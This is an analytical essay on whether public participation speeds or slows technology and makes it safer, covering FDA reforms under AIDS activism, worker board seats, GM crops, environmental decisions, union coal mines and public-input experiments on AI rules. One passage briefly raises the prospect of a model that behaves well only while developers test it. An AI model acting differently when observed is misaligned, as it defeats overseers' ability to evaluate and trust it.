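Unlike the Cambridge residents who feared a new technology, people with AIDS were afraid they would die before one arrived. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Anthony Fauci, who led the federal institute responsible for AIDS research, says that under the old system patients couldn't get an experimental drug outside a clinical trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then took several years to approve it. Fauci says this approach had worked for other diseases but was "ill-suited" to HIV, "and the activists knew it".

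In 1987 the FDA set up formal ways for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials, and in 1988 it began expedited approval of some drugs for conditions such as AIDS. A "parallel track" followed in 1990, according to *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits confrontations organized by the activist group ACT UP with speeding up approvals by at least two years. Activists also persuaded federal agencies to put patients and lay experts on their decision-making bodies.

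The two-year figure is a historian's judgment about a single episode. Drug companies and a deregulating White House also wanted faster approval, and from 1992 companies paid the FDA fees that let it hire more reviewers. Still, the 1987 and 1988 reforms came before the fees, and it's hard to explain those reforms without the activists.

The FDA saved part of the time by accepting weaker evidence. Under the accelerated approval program that began in 1992, a company can win approval by showing that its drug improves a surrogate measure, such as a blood test result that is reasonably likely to predict longer life. The company must then run further trials, and the label must say that a clinical benefit has not yet been established. If the later trials fail, the FDA may withdraw the drug, as *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* explains.

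Surrogate measures can mislead. In Concorde, a large British and French trial reported in 1994, healthy people with HIV who took the drug AZT early had higher counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys. After three years, however, they were no more likely to be alive than people who had waited. But in 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that turned HIV into a manageable disease, in about six weeks. If it had waited for proof that the drug improved survival, many more people would have died.

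The activists changed drug policy in two ways. They told officials things about patients that the old trial rules ignored, which could make research both faster and better. They also persuaded the FDA to accept more uncertainty in exchange for speed, which is a movement along the frontier because patients get drugs sooner but know less about them. Patients with a fatal disease had good reason to want that exchange and bore most of the risk, whereas neighbors of a data center are in nearly the opposite position.

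### Patient involvement and trial enrollment

Clinical trials also provide some of the best causal evidence that consulting people saves time. Many trials run late because too few patients join. Only 56% of the trials funded by one large British program reached their original recruitment target, and 32% needed an extension.

*Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 studies of trials that patients or other lay people helped to run. Its main analysis pooled seven studies that randomly assigned potential participants to receive either the usual materials or invitations or ones that lay people had helped with. Lay involvement raised the odds of joining a trial by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%).

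If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally join, an odds ratio of 1.16 means about 114 would. A team that invites patients at a steady pace would then finish 24 months of recruiting in about 21. Based on the confidence interval, the time saved could be anywhere from a week to five and a half months. These estimates don't account for the time spent consulting patients, which Crocker and colleagues didn't measure.

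The improvement came from modest input. In most of the randomized studies, lay people helped write, test or present information for patients. Many of the projects also brought in designers or other professionals, who may have contributed to the improvement. Crocker and colleagues found no study of whether enrollment changed when patients helped choose a trial's question or design the trial, the roles in which they would have the most influence.

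Less rigorous studies reported larger effects. When Crocker and colleagues added twelve non-randomized studies, the pooled odds ratio rose to 1.87, but the results varied widely. In one study, Catholic church partners planned and ran recruitment of Mexican Americans for a diabetes prevention trial, and the odds of joining were 13 times higher than with the researchers' own methods. In another, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds fell by more than half. Its researchers suggested that people may not have wanted their congregation to know about their illness.

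Across all the studies, involvement seemed to help much more when at least one of the people involved had lived with the condition. The odds ratio was 3.14 in those projects and 1.07 in the rest. This fits the idea that patients contribute knowledge, not just goodwill. But the comparison wasn't randomized, so the two groups of projects may have differed in other ways.

### Workers on German company boards

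Economists have also studied what happens when people outside management get actual votes, by looking at workers on company boards. Patients who read a leaflet about a trial have no such power over it. According to a well-known argument, giving workers these votes should hurt investment. Suppose a €1 million machine would earn €1.2 million and can't be resold. If workers can use their board seats to demand a quarter of the earnings, the owners are left with €0.9 million, so they don't buy the machine.

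Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom*, using a change in German law. Stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the company's executives. A 1994 reform abolished the requirement for smaller corporations founded on or after August 10 of that year, but kept it permanently for older ones. The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, and Jäger and colleagues found no sign that founders had timed their companies around it. They compared corporations founded up to two years before the cutoff with those founded up to two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed.

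Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages. After allowing for differences between a company's workers, the main estimates rule out a pay increase of more than about 4%. Investment did not fall either, and fixed assets per worker, such as buildings and equipment, were an estimated 56% to 80% higher in the companies with worker seats.

Those estimates are very large, but their standard errors are about half their size, so the true effect could be anything from roughly nothing to a tripling. The estimated effect on output per worker was between 2% and 8%, with standard errors of more than 10 percentage points. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, led with the finding that capital stocks were 40 to 50 percent larger. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, now write only that these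 companies had "if anything, slightly higher capital intensity". The cautious wording is better, because the study is good evidence against a large fall in investment but weak evidence for a rise.

One reason for the small effects is that the workers had little power. Shareholders kept two thirds of the seats and could always outvote them. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) gives this as one of three explanations for the limited impact of such laws generally. Jäger and Schoefer report larger gains in labor productivity after a 1991 law in Finland, where companies and workers negotiate the form of representation and usually settle on sharing information. They found no significant effect on productivity growth across reforms in 14 European countries, though those estimates are imprecise.

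An AI company that gave the public a third of its board seats might not get the same results. Workers know the business from the inside, and they have an interest in its growth because they lose their jobs if it fails. The general public may not share that interest. Investment is also only a rough proxy for technological progress.

### Genetically modified crops and the fear of backlash

Asilomar seems to show that settling a question among experts, without the public, can lead to conflict later. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that hearings, draft laws and lawsuits followed the scientists' agreement, along with "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety". Perhaps an earlier public debate would have prevented some of this. But the public also learned from Asilomar that scientists themselves were worried, so more publicity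 at that stage could have started the same fight sooner.

Cambridge officials believe that involving the public has kept residents calm about the city's laboratories. The Cambridge Public Health Department's presentation *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that recent disputes about laboratories in the city concern nuisance and housing, while fear drives the debate in outlying towns. The officials are judging their own program, and residents have lived beside these laboratories for decades, which would probably calm people under any rules.

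European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops is the usual cautionary example of public backlash. In late 1996 American soybeans engineered to survive a weedkiller began arriving in European ports, mixed with ordinary beans. European regulators had approved them, but most shoppers had never been consulted. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, so the public had little reason to trust official assurances about food. By 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and several governments had said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. After a 2015 law let member countries ban GM cultivation, more than half of them did.

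Consulting people in the early 1990s might not have saved genetically modified food in Europe. Companies might have learned to start with a labeled product that shoppers had some reason to want. But British supermarkets sold such a product from 1996, a cheap tomato paste clearly marked as genetically modified, and it sold well until the wider controversy led them to stop stocking it.

A lack of consultation can't explain the backlash by itself. American regulators hadn't asked shoppers either, and American soy carried no label, yet more than nine in ten acres of American soybeans were eventually GM. Britain had also consulted a small lay panel in 1994, which questioned experts about plant biotechnology and cautiously supported it, while asking for labels and strict regulation. Hardly anyone outside the panel noticed, and it did nothing to prevent the revolt five years later.

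When governments asked larger numbers of people, the answer was often no. Britain held a national debate called *GM Nation?* in 2003. Most participants were hostile, as one would expect of volunteers, so the organizers also recruited groups of people who hadn't taken a side. These people became more worried about the risks as they learned more, although they also saw more potential in some uses, such as medicine. In Switzerland, two thirds of voters rejected sweeping limits on genetic engineering in 1998, but in 2005, 56% voted for a narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on GM crops, which the Swiss parliament has since extended several times.

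Earlier consultation might therefore have brought the refusal forward instead of preventing it. It would not have put GM crops in European fields any sooner, but it could still have been useful. Companies would have spent less on crops they couldn't sell in Europe and might have put the money into medicines, which Europeans were more willing to accept.

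## Whether public input makes decisions safer

The undecided people recruited for Britain's GM debate grew more worried about the crops' risks as they learned more. Acting on that worry made Britain safer only if the crops were dangerous; otherwise it protected nobody and kept a useful product out of the fields. More public input doesn't always make decisions safer, because people can be wrong about a hazard, and they can care about some victims more than others.

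### What residents notice and what they misjudge

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. The government banned the sale of local sheep and told farmers the ban would last about three weeks. Its scientists had assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as clay does, but the peaty soil of the hills does not, and the last restrictions stayed in place until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, described a later experiment in which scientists fenced sheep into small plots treated with a mineral that absorbs caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later gave up the experiment for much the same reason.

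The farmers knew the sheep and the land, though they knew little about caesium. Residents can also raise harms that officials aren't counting. An engineer who compares highway routes by cost per mile has no reason to consider noise until the people beside the road complain. An official who expects to defend a permit in public also has a reason to check it first, even if nobody in the audience knows anything useful.

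People also misjudge risks in predictable ways. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that Americans overestimated deaths from vivid causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common diseases. Their subjects thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about fifteen times as many. A public that misjudges risks can push a government to spend money on small dangers and neglect large ones.

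But some of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from different values rather than mistakes about numbers. When the same psychologists asked people to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The students and League members gave nuclear power some of the lowest estimates on the list for deaths in a normal year, but expected a very large number of deaths in a disastrous year. The experts' rankings mostly followed average annual deaths. Someone who worries more about a rare disaster than about the same number of deaths spread over many years is making a value judgment, which experts have no special authority to correct.

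The outcome also depends on who takes part. Newig, Challies and colleagues (2017), in *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance*, point out that opening a decision to outsiders can bring in environmental groups that officials had ignored, or let opposing interests outnumber them. If a hearing takes place during working hours, a company can send paid staff while a volunteer has to take the day off. Local decisions also tend to favor economic development over the environment. Organizers can correct some of this by inviting groups that would otherwise be missing and paying their costs.

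Officials can't easily invite everyone a decision affects. If a hearing persuades a town to move an incinerator from a neighborhood whose residents attend meetings to one whose residents don't, the officials have listened to the public without reducing total pollution. People in other countries and people not yet born are always absent.

### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a vote is more accurate than the people casting it. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance p of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is

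P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem is that if p is above one half, a majority of three or more is likelier to be right than a single voter, and P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, P approaches 0.

The last column below drops the assumption of independence. Suppose that on four questions in ten, everyone has read the same misleading news story, which leaves each voter with only a 40% chance of being right. On the other six, each voter has a 65% chance, so the average voter is still right 55% of the time.

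| Voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Right 55% on average, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 61% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 60% |

A majority vote among 101 slightly informed people is right far more often than any one of them if their errors are independent. If they share the same errors, the majority gets nearly all of the misleading questions wrong, so most of that advantage disappears and even a million voters would be right only 60% of the time.

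Matching one expert who is right 90% of the time would take about 165 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. But ten experts who trained in the same field and rely on the same data may make the same mistakes, and so be little better than one. Adding a few people who make different mistakes can help such a panel even if each of them is less accurate, as the sheep farmers could have helped the government's scientists.

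Discussion can help or hurt a group's judgment. It makes each member more likely to be right when someone who knows something tells the others, but it makes their errors less independent when a confident speaker persuades everyone of the same falsehood. Condorcet's jury theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a dam will leak. It doesn't apply to whether cheaper electricity is worth losing a valley, and a majority may vote for the dam because they live somewhere else.

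### What happened in 305 environmental decisions

The largest body of evidence on public input and protection from harm comes from a research group led by Jens Newig at Leuphana University in Germany. The group gathered published case studies of public decisions about the environment, such as river plans, dam permits and waste sites. It searched in four languages for work published up to 2014 and found more than 2,000 cases (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019, *Learning in participatory environmental governance*). It kept the 639 with enough detail and drew 307 of them at random. The main analysis uses 305 of these, from 22 Western democracies.

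Three trained readers scored each case separately on 259 scales, mostly from 0 to 4. They met to fix mistakes but didn't have to agree. Each final score is an average that gives more weight to the scores readers felt sure of. The reliability of the scores was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The readers scored each decision's environmental outcome against what would have happened under business as usual, from −4 for the worst possible outcome to 4 for the best. A plan to restore a short stretch of the River Brent in London, which engineers had confined to a concrete channel, scored 2.6.

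The group separated three aspects of participation: who took part, how intensively they communicated, and how much power over the decision the organizers gave them. A committee that drafts the plan scores higher on power than a hearing where officials only listen. All three predicted how strongly a decision protected the environment, even after the group accounted for the aims of the agency in charge. Power was the most reliable predictor. More intensive communication was associated with better protection of nature but not of human health, which is closer to what people usually mean by safety.

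The effect of power is small. In *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, Rose, Newig and Jager (2025) estimated it for 303 of the cases. One standard deviation more power was associated with a score about 0.2 points higher, which is a thirteenth of the Brent plan's score. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 0.4, and the estimate wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The estimates were larger, about 0.3, for deliberation (reasoned discussion rather than bargaining) and for the agency's own concern for the environment.

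How well ordinary citizens were represented made almost no difference to the score. Strong representation of conservation interests raised it by about 0.2 points, and strong representation of development interests lowered it by about the same amount. This fits the worry about organized groups, since the same rules can help or harm the environment depending on who takes part.

These results leave it unclear why power helps. If participants improved decisions by teaching officials, as the sheep farmers tried to, processes in which people learned more should have produced stronger provisions. Newig and colleagues found no significant effect of learning after controlling for other features of the process, and adding learning to the equation hardly changed their estimate for power. In *Pathways to Implementation*, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2019) used a different statistical method on much the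 same cases and concluded that participation worked partly by building participants' skills and bringing their views closer together. The data probably can't show which explanation is right, because skills, trust and agreement tend to rise together.

Thomas Beierle had reached a more enthusiastic conclusion in 2002, from 239 American cases over about thirty years. He asked whether involving stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in a decision, lowered its quality. In most of the cases with relevant evidence, stakeholders improved on the existing plan and contributed new information or ideas. Intensive processes that aimed for consensus scored higher than ordinary hearings. However, Beierle's larger study with Jerry Cayford found that some groups reached agreement by leaving out difficult issues or people, which can make a decision look excellent to those who took part.

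### Willing agencies, published cases and unfinished plans

An agency that already wants a strict plan may be more willing to share power, especially if it expects participants to agree with it. In *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) found that most of the high correlations between participation and environmental standards largely disappeared once they allowed for the agency's goals, but the effect of sharing power remained. However, the people who read the case studies for the paper had to infer those goals, and any motive they missed could still be inflating the estimated effect of sharing power.

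The same analysis is more favorable to citizen participation than the later one. Better representation of citizens was associated with stronger health protection and, in disputes about where to put a facility, with stronger provisions. Residents know most and have most to lose in these settings.

All of the cases come from published accounts, and most decisions are never written up. If researchers prefer to write about citizens who prevented environmental damage and officials who caused it by deciding in private, participation will look better than it is. A preference for exposing sham consultations would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger. Random sampling doesn't help, because the group could sample only from published cases.

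The scoring may also be biased because the same readers judged both the process and its result from the same text, so a warm account of people cooperating could raise both scores. Newig and his coauthors considered this "halo effect" and thought it unlikely to distort the results much, since most case authors had judged the text of the agreement for themselves.

A strong provision may also never be carried out, so a strict plan may do less good than a mild one that is. The readers judged the written decision and its likely effects, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the environmental problem was solved. *Participation improves environmental governance*, an early analysis of 250 cases by Jager, Challies and colleagues, found that collaboration was more strongly related to action on the ground in North America than in Europe.

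The score also leaves out what a community gives up. A decision to reject a dam can score well for protecting a river, even though the community loses the electricity the dam would have produced. So even if public input caused the higher scores, some of the added protection could have come from giving up progress.

### Deaths and injuries in union coal mines

Coal mines offer evidence on actual harm. American miners' unions give a say over safety to the workers who could be crushed or burned. A union safety committee can inspect the mine and accompany government inspectors. In extreme cases, the main union's contract with a group of coal companies also lets the committee shut down a hazardous section.

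*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and nonunion mines, using data on 2,645 underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. It adjusted for differences such as size, age, productivity, region and mining method. Unionization was associated with 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths (95% confidence intervals). The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 in the data, 75 of them in union mines.

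Union mines also reported over 25% more nontraumatic injuries, such as strains that develop slowly. Morantz's explanation is that nonunion miners may be afraid to report an injury, or may not think of a sore back as one. Deaths are hard to hide, and a broken leg is harder to hide than a sore back. As this explanation predicts, the apparent benefit of unions was larger for injuries that are harder to leave out of reports.

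Earlier studies had found no such benefit. One study of 213 mines in 1978 found more injuries in union mines, including relatively serious ones. Morantz criticizes this research for small or unrepresentative samples and, in the oldest studies, very poor injury reporting. Constant strikes may also have kept unions from doing much about safety in the 1970s. If so, a formal say isn't enough to improve safety when unions and mine operators can barely work together.

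Unions weren't assigned to mines at random. Most researchers think miners in dangerous mines are likelier to unionize, which would hide part of the unions' safety benefit. The bias could also run the other way, because an owner who spends little on safety may spend a lot on defeating unions, though Morantz knew of no study that confirmed this. The comparison also couldn't account for differences in miners' pay or background. Following individual mines as they gained or lost a union would normally help, but only about 6% of mines changed union status, and more than half of those went through a major disruption around the same time, such as a new owner or a collapse in production.

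Despite these gaps, I find the mine evidence more convincing than the environmental scores, because it is based on counts of injuries and deaths rather than readers' opinions of a plan.

### Hazards that the public has never met

Miners have advantages as judges of safety because they see the roof they work under, small accidents warn them about larger ones, and they suffer if they are wrong. Some people affected by AI are in a similar position. Someone who loses a welfare payment because software misread a form knows about a fault that the developer may never have seen. A nurse who uses a diagnostic system every day may notice which patients it fails. For harms like these, the evidence from mines and environmental disputes is a reasonable guide, and it supports giving such people some power over the system as well as a place to complain.

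Public input is a poor guide to whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, or whether a model behaves well only while developers are testing it. Hardly anyone has experience of either, and the company holds most of the evidence. Under Condorcet's conditions, people with almost no information could have a chance of being right that is above or below 50%. They would also learn from the same few news stories and company statements, so their errors would be far from independent, however many people were asked. Specialists should do better individually, but many rely on the same tests, and a flaw in a test could mislead them all.

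The environmental cases closest to AI's larger dangers concern technical hazards that could last for decades or longer, such as the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Rose and colleagues found no clear sign that participation suits such problems badly, as critics have long argued on the grounds that people prefer benefits now and lose interest when a threat is distant and uncertain. For long-term problems, one standard deviation more deliberation was associated with a score more than 0.5 points higher, compared with 0.2 for short-term ones. Greater uncertainty about the problem didn't lower the score.

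That is encouraging, but the gap between the two estimates is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Only 29 cases involved very long-term problems, and 95% of all the cases were regional or local. Nuclear waste is also a more familiar hazard than advanced AI. Physicists know how quickly it decays, and people at a hearing can question geologists who have studied the rock, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a model that doesn't exist yet.

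One response is to give each group the question it can answer best: the public would decide how large a chance of disaster is acceptable, and for what benefit, and specialists would estimate whether a particular model exceeds it. This division is hard to maintain because when specialists' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, whoever chooses among them effectively makes the decision. Public questioning could still help by making companies show their evidence to outside experts, even if the people asking couldn't judge it themselves.

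The staff of AI companies are the nearest equivalent to miners. They can see test results that outsiders can't, and a staff committee could have the power to stop a release, as a union committee can close part of a mine. But a miner who ignores a bad roof mainly endangers the crew, while an engineer who approves a dangerous model mostly endangers strangers and may own shares that rise when it is released. Staff might therefore protect the public much less well than miners protect each other.

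Reported faults would probably rise under such a committee, as reports of minor injuries did in union mines, so counting them would be a poor way to judge it. Researchers would have to look instead at harms that a company can't leave out of its reports, as Morantz did with deaths.

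## What happened when the public was asked about AI rules and model behavior

AI companies have asked the public how a chatbot should talk about politics and what software may buy without permission, which people can answer from ordinary experience. They have not asked whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. Taiwan's government asked citizens what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with AI, and then wrote a law. None of these exercises seems to have delayed a model, and the one that compared models found almost no loss of performance. But the companies kept every important decision for themselves, which may be why asking the public did so little to slow them or weaken their models.

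### Rules for a chatbot from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to train a language model on rules that members of the public had proposed. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote the trilemma whitepaper, helped lead the work, so it was an early trial of the "fourth path" by people who had proposed it. Anthropic published the main results that October, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) later described in full how the model compared with one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

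Anthropic already had a training method that used a list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle on the list. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses more like the ones picked. Because the principles are in plain English, people with no technical training can propose them.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, though not necessarily in race. The organizers turned away anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The others used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before writing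 one, which reduced duplicate and nonsensical statements.

Participants cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant submissions, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no way to report anything.

Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, which doesn't match the paper's figure for participants.) Each statement got this score:

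score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.45. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. However, the scoring gave the smaller group something close to a veto. Its weakness is that it excludes contested statements, so the participants' constitution contained the least about the questions on which Americans disagree most.

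The organizers set the cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities.

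### How the public's model compared

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both were the size of Claude Instant 1.2, which was a lightweight model even in 2023 and is far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now of historical interest.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
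| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, based on raters who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent on all four tests, but report that the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but in the text a high score is good.) Any loss of safety from using the public's rules was therefore small, though raters judged only conversations and not catastrophic risks.

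The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which its constitution explicitly mentioned. The test uses questions that the given information can't settle, such as which of two people was bad at math, and measures how often the model falls back on a stereotype. But because there was only one model for each constitution, nobody knows how much the scores would have varied between training runs with the same constitution.

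The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion. That may be what the participants wanted, since they had asked for impartiality. People can want a chatbot to stay out of politics without wanting it to share their views. On factual questions, the public's model was often more forthcoming. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

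Neither set of tests measured how faithfully the model followed the public's rules, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet measured this for individual principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which came from the public's constitution. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document written mostly by its own staff.

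### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with ways to bring democratic input into AI, and nearly a thousand teams applied. The company said at the outset that the results would not be binding, at least for now.

One of the funded teams, led by Andrew Konya, gave the clearest figures on cost. The team asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and questions about wars. It used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into draft policies, revised the drafts with comments from experts and the public, and held a final vote. The team reported that the process could take two weeks and cost about $10,000 with more than 1,500 participants. Between 75% and 81% of the people it surveyed supported the resulting guidelines.

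OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked for public input on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

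This figure probably overstates how well the Model Spec itself matched people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model could have predicted which response people would like even where the Model Spec was vague. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different set would have given a different percentage. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

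OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model, and sent them through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that the company adopted some, including changes to its guidance on political content. OpenAI rejected a proposal, favored by participants, to let the models write political messages tailored to particular audiences. Participants also favored allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI accepted in principle but put off to do more research and product work first.

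OpenAI's refusal on political messages is a small example of a company overriding the public for the sake of safety. A participant who sees one conversation where a user asks for a leaflet for young farmers has little reason to object. OpenAI worried that someone could use the same permission to produce millions of individually targeted messages, which no single conversation would reveal. It says participants judged each behavior in isolation and didn't weigh erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence.

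So the participants may have been willing to accept the danger, or they may never have seen it in the survey. OpenAI could have found out by explaining its concern to the same people and asking again, but it did not check its final proposals with them. It also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that OpenAI considers most important. In that hierarchy, the company's own platform-wide rules outrank those that developers and users can adjust.

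### Stanford's forums with AI companies

Participants in OpenAI's survey worked alone, but Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a slower, group-based method called deliberative polling. Organizers survey a representative sample, give everyone balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Any change in their answers suggests how the wider public's views might shift if it had the same chance to learn about the subject.

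Meta paid for an early use of this method on AI. Its 2023 forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* and the lab's final report by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. They discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Tech Policy Press reported that participants in this forum and a later one were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies properly informed users.

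In November 2025 the lab held a forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for a user. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined Meta in supporting it, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants welcomed agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. Participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

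Participants became more willing to let agents act independently if users kept control over privacy and gave final approval. If people behave as they answered, these safety features could help companies deploy more agents, so safety and progress would support each other. But requiring final approval slows agents down, and some users will probably stop reading the requests and click "yes".

Meta's account of the forum doesn't name any product that a company changed as a result. Participants mostly asked for things companies already had some reason to offer, such as clear labels and a chance to confirm a purchase, so even if a company later added them, it would be hard to show that the forum was the cause.

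### AI agents that speak for people

The newest method could make public input even cheaper. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent interview a person about AI safety policy and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that such agents could take part in more discussions than anyone has time for and examine confidential information that a company can't readily share with the public. Access to that information might help with questions like whether a model could assist in making a virus.

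Each discussion divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the person's own:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

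In almost 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people, an agent had more influence if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences as numbers. Speaking later also helped. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than agents built on four other companies' models. Agents like these could repeat an old problem with public meetings, because people who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, would get more of what they want.

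Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three processes. In one, participants joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent spoke for them, and in the third they told a single AI model what they wanted and it wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Participants were least satisfied with the single model, and using an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion.

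But even in direct discussion, the participant was the only human, alongside four agents playing invented people, and the budget they were dividing was imaginary. The experiment shows that people like being part of the conversation, even with machines, but not how they would feel about losing a real argument with their neighbors.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

In early 2024, scammers in Taiwan ran social media ads in which AI-generated copies of famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, recommended fake investments. In March the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask what it should do. Thousands of people volunteered for an online assembly, and the organizers chose 447 by lottery to match the country's population. They met in 44 virtual rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day.

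The assembly settled on three measures. Platforms would have to label ads without a verified signature as probable scams. They would be liable for losses from deepfake ads that people hadn't asked to see, and the government could slow down platforms that refused to comply. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package and the rest could live with it.

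The cabinet approved a set of anti-fraud bills on May 9 (Taipei Times, 2024). The legislature passed the main one on July 12, according to Taiwan Today, and it took effect on July 31. Tang has said that regulation came two months after the assembly. That is about right for the cabinet's approval of the bills, but the legislature passed the main one nearly four months after the assembly, which is still fast.

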